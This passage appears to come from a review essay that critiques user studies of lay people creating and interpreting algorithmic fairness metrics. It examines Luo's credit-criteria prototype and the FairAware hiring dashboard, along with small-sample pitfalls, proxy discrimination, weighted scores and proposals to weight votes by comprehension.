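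Most people formed their ideas by going through the model's features. Thirteen imagined how the system might disadvantage others, and five drew on disadvantages of their own, such as being an immigrant. Thirteen people changed which groups to protect. One of them, a 27-year-old hardware engineer (P7), wanted to protect applicants over 65 as well as those under 25, whereas studies of this dataset usually treat only the young as a protected age group.

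### The four modules

The prototype had a module for each of four ways to make a criterion. The table shows how many criteria of each type participants ended up with, including some that the researchers programmed by hand because the software couldn't express them.

| Module | What the user does | Criteria | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a metric | Picks features, groups and one of the eight metrics | 15 | 8 |
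| Combine metrics | Joins several metrics into one criterion | 8 | 6 |
| Create an outcome metric | Builds a conditional probability from menus | 6 | 5 |
| Create a procedural metric | Sets rules on how the model uses features | 18 | 12 |

In the first module, the user selects a feature, divides its values into a protected group and everyone else, picks a metric and types in a threshold. P8, an IT manager, chose equal opportunity for the job feature and made unskilled workers the protected group. Under that criterion, unskilled workers with good credit must have the same chance of approval as other people with good credit.

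The second module joins these criteria. AND requires the model to satisfy all of them, while OR requires at least one. "If-Not" makes the second criterion a fallback if the model can't meet the first. Users can also give each criterion a weight between 0 and 1.

The third module does the selecting and counting that basic arithmetic couldn't do in FairHIL. The user chooses a probability from a menu, such as the chance that the model predicts good credit, and then adds conditions. A condition can be the applicant's actual credit rating or the value of a feature. One participant built this:

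P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, foreign worker, has delayed payments in the past)

This is the approval rate of a single group. It becomes a fairness metric only when the user compares it with another group's rate or a target, so menus alone don't remove the difficulty that FairHIL's users faced.

In the fourth module, users write rules on cards and attach them to features. A card can require that a feature contributes to the predictions, that it doesn't, that it counts for more or less than another feature, or that it has a particular weight. Users can also require the model to apply the same process to everyone. These rules have no standard metric, so the software reports the percentage that the model satisfies. A model that satisfies three of five rules scores 60%, which is too low for a user who accepts a departure of at most 20% from a perfect score.

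Before the study, six other people without AI training tried sketches of all four modules. Their comments led the researchers to split the work into smaller steps and to show results immediately.

### From a worry about women to a formula

P6, a 26-year-old woman who works in education, feared that historical bias against women had entered the model. She didn't mind the model receiving applicants' gender, but she said "there shouldn't be any prediction difference" between two people who differed only in gender.

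Her criterion has two halves joined by AND:

- Changing an applicant's gender never changes the prediction (counterfactual fairness).
- P(Ŷ = 1 | woman) = P(Ŷ = 1 | man) (demographic parity).

The first half is almost exactly what she had said. The second goes further by requiring equal approval rates for men and women even if the two groups differ in other ways. Luo doesn't explain how she got from one to the other. One clue may be her remark about combining metrics, that for a model to be totally fair, "it feels like it should satisfy all of them". The proofs by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues show that this is usually impossible.

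P6 wanted her threshold at zero. She called it an ideal to strive for and doubted that a real model would reach it. Luo doesn't report whether the model passed her criterion, but an example from the earlier credit research suggests it would fail. A model with the same accuracy, trained on the same data, approved 124 of 145 men (85.5%) and 46 of 55 women (83.6%). Most specialists would accept that 1.9-point gap, but it exceeds P6's threshold.

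With 145 men and 55 women, the approval rates can be exactly equal only at 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. The highest equal rate short of approving everyone is 80%. To reach it, the bank would have to refuse eight more men and two more women, which would meet P6's demand for parity without helping any women.

The rule for passing may be even stricter. In the appendix, Luo describes a model as fair if its departure from the ideal is less than the threshold. No departure is less than zero, so on a literal reading even a perfect model would fail when the threshold is zero. In the main text, Luo describes a model as unfair only if its departure exceeds the threshold, so the software may have let a perfect model pass.

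#### What AND can cost

The two halves of P6's criterion can also conflict, like the combinations that the teams in the *EARN Fairness* study agreed on. For example, suppose a model ignores gender and approves everyone with at least 50 points, which is 80 of 100 men and 60 of 100 women. If 20 women and 10 men scored between 45 and 49, giving every woman 5 extra points would equalize the approval rates. But flipping gender would then change the decisions for those 30 people, and the score for counterfactual fairness would fall from 100% to 85%.

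The bank could instead drop the features that separate the men from the women, but that might make its predictions worse. Someone has to decide which sacrifice is acceptable, and joining criteria with AND doesn't allow for that decision.

All eight combined criteria used AND rather than OR, weights or a fallback. Luo interprets this as a preference for strict rules. That may be right, but here too nobody had to build a model that met every demand. Luo acknowledges that metrics can conflict, and suggests weights or an order of priority as alternatives.

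Participants were more flexible about how many of their criteria had to pass. Of the thirteen who set priorities, eight required a certain number of criteria to pass, though only two of those eight required all of them. The other five cared only about the criteria at the top of their list.

### How new the new metrics were

Luo counts 32 of the 47 criteria as participants' own and concludes that people strongly preferred these to existing metrics. The figure is hard to interpret because participants knew from the start that their task was to create criteria. Many of the 32 also have forms that specialists would find familiar. Eight combine existing metrics, ten exclude features, and three are the model's overall false negative rate, the share of people with good credit whom it refuses. The other 11 would be less familiar.

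The three false negative rates don't compare groups. In the loan example, the lender refuses 12 of the 60 people in group A who would repay and 8 of the 40 in group B, so the overall rate is 20 out of 100, or 20%. If the lender instead refused none of the 60 in group A and 20 of the 40 in group B, the overall rate would still be 20%, even though half of the people in group B who would repay couldn't get a loan.

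These criteria still express a recognisable idea of fairness, that a bank shouldn't turn away people who deserve a loan. The Italian loan officers who wanted to accept everyone who could afford to repay had much the same idea. *I think this is fair* set aside four participants who equated fairness with accuracy, so this study improves on it by being able to include such views. But if a bank published its false negative rate as proof of fairness, the public would learn nothing from it about discrimination.

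Luo stresses that participants arrived at this rate independently, since the cards didn't show it. But the cards did show equal opportunity, and this rate is only the reverse of the approval rate that equal opportunity compares.

Of the 15 criteria that used existing metrics, only two covered protected features, one for age and one for gender. The other 13 applied those metrics to features such as a person's job. Participants therefore departed from specialist practice more in whom they wanted to protect than in the mathematics they used.

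Participants also disagreed. P12, who works in education, wanted the model to ignore the purpose of a loan. P9, who works in computing, thought an applicant who wanted to start a business should have priority over an otherwise identical applicant who wanted to buy a television. A bank can't follow both, and the study had no stage for participants to settle their differences.

### Rules about features

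Ten of the 18 procedural criteria only ruled features out. P11, who works in law, wanted to remove the gender, foreign-worker status and telephone features from the model. The other eight criteria were more complex. P16, a 19-year-old in computing, wrote one with five rules: credit history and savings must count, gender and age must not, and credit history must count more than anything else.

Counting the rules a model obeys is a crude way to score P16's criterion. A model that gives gender and age tiny weights but obeys the other three rules scores 60%. It would score the same if its weight for gender were 50 times as large but still below that of credit history. The credit model in the *EARN Fairness* study had near-zero weights for gender and age, but it would still have broken both of P16's rules about them. Allowing a small weight would make more sense than requiring exactly zero, and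 some participants asked only for "low importance".

Ranking features by weight also needs care because a weight depends on the feature's unit. In a logistic regression, the weight of a loan's duration is 12 times as large if the duration is in years instead of months, although the predictions are identical. Unless the researchers first put all features on a common scale, the same model could pass or fail a rule that credit history must outweigh duration, depending on the unit.

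The criteria that excluded features have a simpler problem, which is that the model appears to have used all 20 features in the data. It therefore failed each of these criteria before the software calculated anything. The failure is still useful because it shows that the bank would need to train a new model without the excluded feature, though the new model might not be any fairer.

#### Why removing a feature may not help

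A model can still discriminate by gender without receiving it, because other features carry some of the same information. Such features are called proxies.

Suppose a bank's clerks used to approve 80% of men and 50% of women, regardless of working hours. Among 100 women, 60 work part-time, compared with 10 among 100 men.

| | Women approved | Men approved | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time | 30 of 60 | 8 of 10 | 38 of 70 (54%) |
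| Full-time | 20 of 40 | 72 of 90 | 92 of 130 (71%) |

The bank now trains a model on these decisions, with working hours but not gender as an input. The model gives full-time workers a 71% chance of approval and part-time workers a 54% chance, although hours didn't affect the clerks' decisions. If the bank approves everyone whose chance is above 60%, it will accept all the full-time workers and none of the part-time ones. It will then approve 90% of the men and 40% of the women, which widens the gap from 30 points to 50.

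This model satisfies a criterion that excludes gender. It also passes the flip test, like the insurer who priced by car colour. But demographic parity reveals the gap, which is a good reason to include the second half of P6's criterion, whether or not she had proxies in mind.

But the bank must know who is a woman to measure the gap. P1, who has a master's degree and works in history, asked why a bank should collect gender at all, then acknowledged that it might need the data for statistics afterwards. In the child welfare interviews, one parent wanted race recorded for the same reason.

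The bank could also remove working hours, but the same problem might then arise with job, housing or savings. P12 wanted decisions to be based on savings and salary, which are clearly relevant to repayment but may also differ between men and women. Each time the bank removes a feature, it loses useful information, and at some point the model can no longer predict who will repay.

Excluding a feature still satisfies people who think it has no place in the decision, such as someone who objects to a bank considering whether a loan applicant has a telephone. It disappoints only people who expect it to equalise the results. Eight of the 18 participants made both procedural and outcome criteria, which is a sensible way to cover both concerns.

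### Three people in a thousand

P7 wanted foreign workers and other applicants to have the same chance of approval if they had bad credit and a short loan:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, duration 0–24 months, foreign worker) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, duration 0–24 months, not a foreign worker)

Without the condition on duration, this criterion would be predictive equality. Luo calls it an improvement on that metric because it compares people with more similar loans. The published explanation gives the limit as one year, but the formula uses 24 months. Either the explanation is wrong or the formula doesn't match what P7 asked for, and nobody would notice such an error from the result on the screen.

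Each added condition also leaves fewer people to compare. The UCI Machine Learning Repository, an online library of research data, publishes the dataset and the meaning of its codes. According to those codes, 963 of the 1,000 applicants are foreign workers and 37 are not, so adding conditions quickly shrinks the second group.

| Applicants who are not foreign workers | Number |
|---|---|
| All | 37 |
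| With bad credit | 4 |
| With bad credit and a loan of up to 24 months | 3 |
| With bad credit and a loan of up to 12 months | 1 |

A group of three people can only have an approval rate of 0, 33, 67 or 100%. If the model approved half of the foreign workers with bad credit and short loans, the gap would be at least 17 points, so the model would fail a 10-point threshold no matter how it treated the three. With only one person in the group, the gap would be 50 points whether or not the model approved them.

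A rate based on so few people is also a poor estimate of the rate for future applicants. If the model approved one of the three, the true approval rate for people like them could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 91%. If the software used only the 200 applicants set aside for testing, as in the earlier credit studies, there was about an even chance that none of the three was among them.

#### Filling the gap with invented applicants

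When a participant defined a group that had no members in the data, the researchers generated some with a Gaussian copula synthesizer. This program learns how common each value is and how strongly the features are correlated, then invents records with similar patterns. The model can make predictions about these invented people, and the software can use those predictions to calculate an approval rate.

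Synthetic records let a session continue and show a user how a criterion works, but they can't supply the missing evidence. Three real borrowers are too few to show much about how people in their position differ from everyone else, so the program has to fill in their savings, jobs and credit histories from patterns in the rest of the data. The resulting gap depends on the program's assumptions as well as the model's behaviour. Luo doesn't mention telling participants which results relied on invented people. For P7's criterion, the program should have reported that the bank had too few such customers to judge.

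P7's age groups have the same problem, because only 18 of the 1,000 applicants are over 65. A tool could warn users of this by showing the number of people in each group as they add conditions.

#### Errors in the labels

The German Credit data has another problem that no participant could have spotted. According to UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the same records from 1973 to 1975, the widely used file has severe errors in the description of its codes. One code covers both single men and women who are or have been married, so nobody can reliably tell an applicant's sex from the data. Any comparison of men and women in this file, including P6's, mixes the two.

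The foreign-worker label is also doubtful. The data labels 96% of a German bank's borrowers in the 1970s as foreign workers, which is hard to believe, and the two codes may well be swapped. If so, P7's three people would be the foreign workers, and a gap that seemed to favour foreign workers would actually favour everyone else.

These errors affect the verdicts participants saw, but they don't undermine the study's findings about how people form criteria. They also show that a well-made criterion can still give a meaningless answer. Even with a good tool, lay users depend on someone else to check the data.

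### Whether the process is feasible

Luo concludes that lay people can take part in this "lengthy, demanding, and complex process" if they have the right information and tools. All 18 participants produced at least one criterion, and some produced five. The average was 2.6 per person, or about 36 minutes of session time per criterion, including the introduction.

Participants rated the overall workload low on NASA-TLX, at 7.00 out of 21, but that figure averages six scales, including physical demand, which was naturally slight. Mental demand averaged 11.89 and effort 10.61. P12 rated mental demand at 20 and effort at 21, yet was almost completely satisfied with her performance. Two others, including P8, the IT manager, thought they had done badly.

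After making their criteria, participants averaged 88.9 out of 100 on a ten-question multiple-choice test of fairness concepts, compared with 53% for Saha and colleagues' online participants on a different test. This is better evidence of understanding than most studies of such tools provide. But the participants had just spent an hour and a half with a researcher who explained the metrics, and they weren't tested beforehand, so we can't tell how much they had learned. The test also didn't check whether people's own formulas expressed their aims.

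The sample was unusually well prepared. Eleven of the 18 participants had master's degrees and three more had bachelor's degrees. Six worked in computing or hardware, including two of the four people without a degree. Saha and colleagues found that people with more education understood fairness rules better, so a typical group of loan applicants would probably find the task harder. The healthcare worker who hadn't finished high school reported little mental demand, which is encouraging but only one person's experience.

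The results are hard to generalize, mainly because the researchers helped participants create their criteria. When participants couldn't express an idea in the prototype, they explained it aloud or sketched it on paper. The researchers then turned it into a precise criterion, asked the participant to confirm it and wrote the code during the session. Of the 47 final criteria, ten exclude features and three measure accuracy. Luo says the prototype supported neither kind, so the researchers probably coded at least those 13 by hand.

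The study therefore shows that educated lay people can explain what they want clearly enough for a programmer to measure it. A bank or regulator could use the same arrangement if it had an analyst present. The study is much weaker evidence that people could do the work with software alone. Designers could easily add a tick box for removing features, which would have covered the ten exclusions, but it would be harder to replace the researcher who asked participants what they meant.

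## Testing understanding directly: 70 users of a hiring dashboard

The 70 people who tried FairAware, a dashboard for checking whether job recommendations are fair, worked alone and online, whereas Luo's participants had a researcher to help them. Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues report the results in *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*. They measured separately whether participants could find a disadvantaged group, whether participants understood the tool and whether participants thought they understood it. Most participants found the group, but the typical score on the test of understanding was below 45%.

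### Job matches with built-in disadvantages

FairAware came out of a Belgian research project on recruitment. The project's web page, imec's *CAPTURE*, describes a planned voicebot that will talk to job seekers and help match them with suitable roles. The project also aims to help recruiters identify biases. While designing FairAware, the researchers consulted 15 people, including inclusion experts, HR employees and a job seeker.

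The dashboard examines software that suggests vacancies to job seekers rather than screening CVs or ranking applicants, so people in a disadvantaged group hear about fewer jobs. The researchers invented 10,000 candidates and 34 vacancies. Each vacancy requires 10 to 12 skills from a list of 18, and a candidate's fit score is the share of those skills the candidate has. Someone with 7 of 10 required skills scores 0.7. The software then either suggests the vacancy or doesn't.

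The researchers built in disadvantages that HR employees had described in interviews. In the data, women have two fewer skills on average and more often have a gap in their employment history. Candidates aged 54 and over also have two fewer skills. If skills are spread at random, losing two out of 18 lowers the average fit score by 2/18, or about 0.11. Because the researchers knew which groups they had disadvantaged, they could check the dashboard's results, which is much harder with real data.

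But people could disagree about whether these disadvantages make the software unfair. It treats a man and a woman with the same skills alike, and the gap between men and women comes entirely from the skills in their records. An HR employee might reasonably conclude that women need better access to training, or that CVs leave out skills women have, and see nothing wrong with the matching itself.

### Four metrics and one overall score

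FairAware offers four metrics under simpler names.

| Name in FairAware | Usual name | What it reports for a group |
|---|---|---|
| Group balance | Demographic parity | The group's suggestion rate minus the average rate |
| Impact ratio | Disparate impact | The group's suggestion rate divided by that of the most favoured group |
| Consistency | Consistency | The average share of a candidate's nearest neighbours who got the same recommendation |
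| What-if fairness | Counterfactual fairness | The share of candidates whose recommendation would change if a feature such as gender were different |

The impact ratio and group balance can give different impressions of the same decisions. Suppose there are equal numbers of men and women, and the software suggests a vacancy to 10% of the men and 7.5% of the women. The impact ratio for women is 0.75, which fails the four-fifths rule. But their group balance is only −1.25 percentage points, because the average rate is 8.75%.

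What-if fairness may miss the built-in disadvantage. The fit score depends only on skills, so changing only a candidate's gender doesn't change the recommendation, as with the insurer who priced by car colour.

FairAware combines the four results into an overall fairness score. It first converts each metric to a common scale on which higher is better, then multiplies it by a weight that the user sets, and adds up the products:

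overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄

Each s is a converted metric, and each w is that metric's weight. Which group comes out worse can depend on the weights, as in an example with two invented groups and weights that add up to 1.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Group balance | 90 | 70 |
| Impact ratio | 70 | 85 |
| Consistency | 95 | 75 |
| What-if fairness | 60 | 90 |
| **Overall, with equal weights** | **78.75** | **80** |
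| **Overall, with 0.7 on consistency and 0.1 on each of the others** | **88.5** | **77** |

With equal weights, the first group is slightly worse off. With most of the weight on consistency, the second group is worse off by 11.5 points, although the software has treated everyone as before. Raising consistency's weight from 0.25 to 0.30 is enough to reverse the order if the other three metrics share the remaining weight equally.

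The designers intended the weights to have this power so that users could express what matters to them. But a weighted sum also lets a good result on one metric make up for a bad result on another. With equal weights, a group that scores 100 on consistency and what-if fairness but only 60 on the other two metrics gets 80 overall, the same as the second group in the table. Software that suggested few jobs to any woman could produce similar scores. Users can't use weights to express that failing the four-fifths rule is unacceptable whatever the other metrics show.

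Users also don't control the conversion to a common scale, and Verheyden and colleagues don't give its formula. An impact ratio of 0.75 could become 75 points, or perhaps 40 because it is below the legal benchmark. With equal weights, that choice alone would change the overall score by almost 9 points, more than enough to reverse the order of the two groups.

The overall score confused some of the people who tried an early version. One asked whether 77% meant that 77 out of 100 people received fair treatment. Another thought that adjusting the weights would change the metrics themselves, so the researchers explained the score more fully in the tutorial.

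### Finding a way around the dashboard

New users start on the Information Page, which gives each metric's definition, an example, a strength and a limitation. The Home Page shows the three groups with the lowest overall scores. Users can also look up the groups for any feature, or combine two features to see, for example, women aged 18 to 33. Background colours from green to red show how good each result is. Hovering over a result shows a one-sentence explanation, and clicking on it opens a more detailed chart.

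On the Experiment Page, users set the weights with sliders or choose a ready-made set. They can also redefine the groups, for instance by changing the age ranges or how many months count as an employment gap. The Causal Analysis Page graphs how the features relate to one another and to the fit score, and a fifth page shows how the candidates are distributed.

When a group is too small, FairAware shows only its name, its size and a label saying there isn't enough data. Luo's users, who could define groups of three people, would have benefited from this label. An early version of FairAware showed the figures with a warning, but two of the five people interviewed about it overlooked the warning and started interpreting the figures. The designers then removed the figures.

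### The participants and the test

The researchers recruited 35 HR employees and 35 job seekers through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. The HR employees served as domain experts, and the job seekers represented people subject to hiring decisions. To qualify, the HR employees had to work in hiring or inclusion and correctly answer at least three of five questions about their field. Sessions lasted 71 minutes on average.

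Participants clicked through a nine-minute tutorial, answered questions about their background and took a test of objective understanding. They then spent about 17 minutes on three tasks with the dashboard:

- choose a feature and name the group that it shows to be worst off
- set the weights to reflect their own idea of fairness
- find another feature that might have contributed to the disadvantage

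Afterwards they took the same test again, rated their own understanding and filled in NASA-TLX.

Verheyden and colleagues had to write the test themselves because no validated test of this kind existed. It has nine items worth 12.5 points.

| Subject | Points | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| The overall score, including how weights affect it and why it needs several metrics | 9 | 72% |
| What consistency and impact ratio mean | 2 | 16% |
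| Reading the causal graph | 1.5 | 12% |

In one multiple-choice item, participants choose what happens to the overall score if a group's balance worsens from 1.3% to −20%. In another, they see two overall scores and several sets of weights, and work out which set produced each score. Almost half of the points are for explanations in the participant's own words. Two researchers independently marked a tenth of these answers and agreed fairly well, and one of them marked the rest.

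The test therefore mainly measures whether people understand FairAware's overall score. Someone who understands demographic parity could still do badly because they didn't follow how the weights work. A person could also do well by learning that more weight on a "green" metric raises the score, without knowing what that metric measures.

Participants' scores on the impact ratio depended on the form of the question. They had to choose what a ratio of 0.75 means and, in a separate question, explain the metric. Of the 40 people who chose the right meaning before the tasks, 16 got no points for their explanation. Verheyden and colleagues conclude that recognising an answer is easier than producing one. But 11 of the 30 people who did not choose the right meaning got full marks for their explanation. They only had to say that the metric compares a group with the most privileged group, which a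 person could do and still misread the number.

The direction of the scale is also easy to get wrong. When discussing how misunderstandings could mislead a group, the researchers themselves write that a high impact ratio indicates unfairness, although by their definition a low ratio does.

### Naming the worst-off group

Of the 70 participants, 42 correctly named the most disadvantaged group for the feature they had chosen. Another 14 gave unclear answers, typically "gender" instead of "female". The remaining 14 were wrong, but most of their answers were vague, and only four named the wrong group. Nearly everyone who named a specific group therefore named the right one.

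This is encouraging because nobody was there to help, but participants could do the task just by picking the group with the lowest overall score on the Home Page, without understanding what the score meant. If women score 72% and men 90%, a user who wrongly thinks that 72 out of 100 women receive fair treatment will still answer "women". The right answer also depended on each participant's weights, so before marking the task, the researchers had to check whether anyone had changed them.

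Neither test scores nor people's ratings of their own understanding predicted who named the right group. Verheyden and colleagues infer that participants spotted biases without necessarily understanding the metrics. The dashboard's layout makes this very plausible, but the statistics add only modest support. The study could easily have missed a 15-point difference in test scores between the 42 people who succeeded and the 28 who didn't, because both groups were small and the scores varied widely.

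More time on the tasks did predict success. The researchers think this means people need more than a short first session with the tool, and participants' comments about early confusion are consistent with that. But the researchers did not assign how long each participant spent, so the extra time may not have caused the better answers. Conscientious people may work slowly and answer carefully, and a specific answer such as "women with an employment gap" takes longer to write than "gender". Those who succeeded were also younger on average, so the two groups differed in more than time.

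The second task, setting the weights, comes closest to choosing a fairness metric. It has no single right answer, and Verheyden and colleagues do not report whether participants' weights matched what they wanted. They asked participants to describe how they chose the weights, and comparing those descriptions with the settings would have been a useful check.

### A small rise in test scores

The median test score rose from 39.6% before the tasks to 43.2% afterwards, which is less than half a point on the 12.5-point test. The difference is statistically significant, but participants had just seen the same questions, and no comparison group took the test twice without using the dashboard. Some of the improvement may have come from practice.

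The figures also don't measure how much FairAware taught people overall. Participants took the first test after the tutorial, so the 39.6% already reflects anything they learned there. The study didn't compare FairAware with a simpler tool, such as a plain table of suggestion rates, so it can't show which explains fairness better.

Scores rose significantly among job seekers but not among HR employees. The difference between the two groups' gains was not significant, so these results don't show that job seekers learned more. The ability to explain the impact ratio hardly changed overall, with 29 people getting full marks before the tasks and 28 afterwards.

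The 22 people who called the Home Page most helpful averaged 58% on the test, compared with 39% for everyone else. The Information Page was the most popular choice, but the 28 people who named it scored no better than the rest. The Home Page displays the overall score, which 72% of the test is about, so people who had understood that page were bound to do well. These results therefore don't show that designers should drop the definitions and keep the summary.

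The typical participant rated the session's mental demand 7 out of 7, the highest possible score, though by then they had also answered a difficult test. Twenty-two people reported feeling overwhelmed in some way. The researchers attribute 16 of these reports to job seekers and two to HR employees, which leaves four unaccounted for, so the size of the difference between the groups is uncertain.

### Feeling familiar and knowing the answer

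Participants' sense of their own understanding was more closely related to familiarity than to their test scores. The table gives correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship.

| | Correlation with subjective understanding | Correlation with test score |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarity with fairness metrics | 0.51 | 0.20 |
| Familiarity with graphs | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Familiarity with statistics | 0.30 | 0.20 |
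| Cognitive load | −0.43 | −0.17 |

Users' subjective understanding of FairAware correlated with their test scores at only 0.26. People who felt familiar with fairness metrics tended to feel they understood the tool, and people who found the session demanding tended to feel they didn't, but neither familiarity nor perceived demand predicted test scores well. Verheyden and colleagues overstate the result when they call familiarity with fairness metrics "unrelated" to objective understanding. That correlation, 0.20, is weak and could be due to chance, but it is not much lower than the 0.26 for subjective understanding.

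Users' opinions of individual pages also didn't always match how they used or understood them. Seven people called the Causal Analysis Page the most helpful part of the dashboard, but only two of them had used it for its intended task, and two others could not read its graph correctly in the test. Five people found the graph hard to interpret but read it correctly.

People's confidence often correlates only weakly with their performance. Across skills from languages to sport, self-rated ability correlates with measured performance at about 0.29 on average. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, found much the same for explanations of AI decisions. They showed 200 people charts with highlights meant to show which parts had determined a simulated AI's decision, and asked them to predict the decision. Self-ratings correlated with correct predictions at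 0.24 or less on average. The correlations were higher, between 0.28 and 0.43, for people whose highlights were fully accurate.

Part of the gap in the FairAware study may come from the wording of the questions. One of the four items measuring subjective understanding asked participants whether they agreed that they didn't understand exactly how the system works but knew how to use it to get insights. A participant who could find the worst-off group and knew little else could honestly agree. That would raise their self-rating, and their low test score would then make them look overconfident even though they had judged themselves accurately.

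Low test scores don't always mean misunderstanding either. Two HR employees who rated their understanding highly gave answers such as "because it is very clear" when asked to explain their reasoning. They may not have understood, or they may not have tried. Others lost points because they hesitated to commit themselves, although the rest of their answers showed insight. Some people may also know how to do something but be unable to explain it. In the experiment by Baer and colleagues, 23 of the people with accurate highlights predicted at least 16 of 20 decisions correctly, but only 12 of those 23 could describe the rule the AI followed.

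These problems make it hard to say how large the gap is, but there is still a gap. Two other participants, who wrote fuller answers, felt confident but had misunderstood particular metrics. A bank or employer can't find out whether its staff can use a fairness tool just by asking them whether they understand it.

### Why HR experience made little difference

HR employees scored about the same as job seekers on the test, felt about as confident and were no better at naming the worst-off group. HR employees with more years of experience did no better than those with fewer. As with the comparison of successful and unsuccessful participants, groups of 35 are too small to rule out a moderate difference.

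The study gave HR employees few chances to use what they know, which makes the result less surprising. Experience in recruitment doesn't teach anyone how a weighted sum works. Recruiters might know from experience that a career break is weak evidence about a bookkeeper's ability, or that one missing certificate rules out a forklift driver while three missing office skills hardly matter. The Italian loan officers contributed this kind of knowledge when they proposed affordability. The FairAware test had no questions that called for it, and the candidates were invented, so experienced recruiters had no real careers to recognise.

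### Quizzes and repeated sessions

Verheyden and colleagues recommend building short quizzes into fairness tools. A pop-up might ask whether the overall score would rise, fall or stay the same if a group's balance worsened, then explain the answer to anyone who got it wrong. They worry that a simple-looking interface will make people feel they understand it and stop them from checking. According to *Explanation Navigator* (2026), earlier research raised a similar concern that simplified explanations of single AI decisions can lead users to overestimate how well they understand the model.

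A quiz would give users feedback, which FairAware currently doesn't. But someone guessing among three answers will be right a third of the time, and many people who chose the right meaning of the impact ratio couldn't explain it. A harder question would be more informative. For example, the tool could show a user the first and second groups from the table above and ask which would come out worse if consistency's weight rose to 0.7. A correct answer requires knowing what the weights do, but it doesn't show that consistency is what the user cares about.

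The researchers also suggest replacing one long session with several short ones and treating the first session's result as preliminary. Preferences might become clearer with practice, and people would have time to absorb the definitions before using the sliders. Eleven participants called the Experiment Page the least helpful, generally because they had reached it too soon. It is unknown whether understanding would keep rising, since the 3.6-point gain comes from a single session.

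Repeated sessions are possible but hard to sustain. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit whose volunteers take surplus food from shops and other donors to charities. Staff, donors, volunteers and charities helped design the software that decides which charity gets each donation. Of the 23 participants, 15 completed all the individual sessions. The other eight dropped out after the first one or two because their schedules or jobs changed. A similar programme for job seekers would probably lose even more participants, since many would find work.

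### Should people who understand more have more say?

Verheyden and colleagues' most controversial proposal is that groups that have to agree on a fairness policy should give more weight to the opinions of people who have shown that they understand the metrics. They fear that a confident participant with a mistaken idea could lead everyone else to a wrong conclusion. This could happen in a discussion like those in the *EARN Fairness* study, where two people dominated one of the teams.

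They direct the criticism at *WeBuildAI*, which they describe as assuming that stronger opinions might reflect deeper engagement. That doesn't quite fit its voting method. Lee and colleagues built a model of each participant's preferences and combined the models' rankings using the Borda rule. With three charities, each model's first choice gets two points, its second choice one and its third choice none. Only the order counts, so a person with a passionate opinion has no more influence than one with a mild preference. The criticism is fair in one respect, because the method includes no check for preferences that rest on a misunderstanding.

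How much a comprehension test would change the group's choice depends on how the group uses the scores. Suppose ten people are choosing between two policies. Six left school early, score 46% on the test and favour the first policy. The other four have degrees, score 60% and favour the second.

| Rule | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| One person, one vote | 6 | 4 |
| Votes weighted by test score | 6 × 0.46 = 2.76 | 4 × 0.60 = 2.40 |
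| Only people who score at least 50% can vote | 0 | 4 |

Weighting the votes narrows the majority, and excluding people who score below a pass mark reverses the result. A pass mark of 50% would also have excluded more than half of the people in the FairAware study, whose median score was 43.2% even at the end.

Political philosophers have debated the same idea for elections under the name epistocracy, a system that gives more power to people who know more. The main objection in *Standpoints, Knowledge, and Power* (Keeling, 2025) is that testing voters would take power from groups that already have little. Jason Brennan, a prominent supporter of testing, expects that the people who passed his exam would be disproportionately white, well-off, educated, employed and male. If so, unemployed job seekers would be less likely to pass.

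The objection is partly about justice and partly about the quality of decisions. Keeling argues that people in marginalised groups know things about disadvantage that others overlook or prefer not to think about, and that an electorate without them would be less competent. People who lose their vote are also less likely to be heard in the discussion before a vote. Keeling proposes a reversed epistocracy, which gives power to people with this kind of social knowledge. In hiring, that would mean testing whether recruiters understand long-term unemployment, as well as whether job seekers understand the impact ratio.

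*Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* answers this objection by arguing that unequal representation is not unjust in itself and that some forms of epistocracy avoid the objection altogether. A company's fairness policy also differs from a national election, and nobody benefits if a group adopts a metric because its most vocal member read the scale backwards.

But the FairAware test is a poor basis for deciding whose opinion counts. It is new, it mostly concerns one dashboard's overall score, and it rewards people who write good explanations. It also mixes up opinions about what is fair with the ability to interpret a metric. A job seeker who thinks that a career break to care for a child should not reduce anyone's chances doesn't need to understand a metric to have a say. Whether an impact ratio of 0.75 shows that career breaks do reduce people's chances is a question about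 the metric, and a wrong answer to it matters. Verheyden and colleagues also suggest testing people before a discussion and teaching them what they have misunderstood, which would address misunderstandings of the metric without taking away anyone's vote on what is fair.

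## What the studies measured and what they left out

The 70 people who used FairAware took a comprehension test, a step most researchers in this field have skipped. The table compares that study with twelve others in which people read, chose, defined or acted on a fairness metric. Participants' answers did not affect an actual decision in any of the thirteen studies, so the table has no column for real consequences.

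| Tool or task | People | Session | Data | What researchers measured | Test of understanding | Comparison condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading one of four written rules | 349 | Online, alone | Invented hiring case | Quiz score, opinion of the rule | Yes | Four different rules |
| Merging rankings in FairFuse | 200 | Five tasks | Student rankings | Correct answers, disparity | Tasks with right answers | Same tool without the metric |
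| Building a mortgage model | 34 | 10 minutes | Mortgage decisions | Features used, gaps between groups | No | Same tool without feedback |
| Judging three rules for child welfare | 12 | 90 minutes, with a researcher | Synthetic cases | Opinions and reasons | No | None |
| Ranking eight metrics in FEE | 18 | 1 hour, with a researcher, then a team meeting | German Credit | Rankings, thresholds | No | None |
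| Choosing a metric for each feature | 30 | Nearly 2 hours, with a researcher | German Credit | Choices, usability | No | None |
| Answering guided questions in Zurich | 109 | One session | Invented job coaching case | Metric chosen, fairness ratings | Calculation only | Unguided choice |
| Comparing two algorithms | 200 | Up to 20 questions, online, alone | Invented people | Metric inferred from choices | No | Small test of a second display |
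| Metric elicitation | 10 | Video call with a researcher | Invented cancer tests | Share of later choices predicted | No | None |
| Correcting loan decisions | 388 | 20 minutes, online, alone | Loan applications | Change in approval ratio | No | None |
| Trying out FairHIL | 17 | 1 hour, with a researcher | Real loan applications | Intentions, ratings, workload | No | None |
| Building criteria from modules | 18 | 95 minutes, with a researcher | German Credit | Criteria, workload | 10 questions, afterwards | None |
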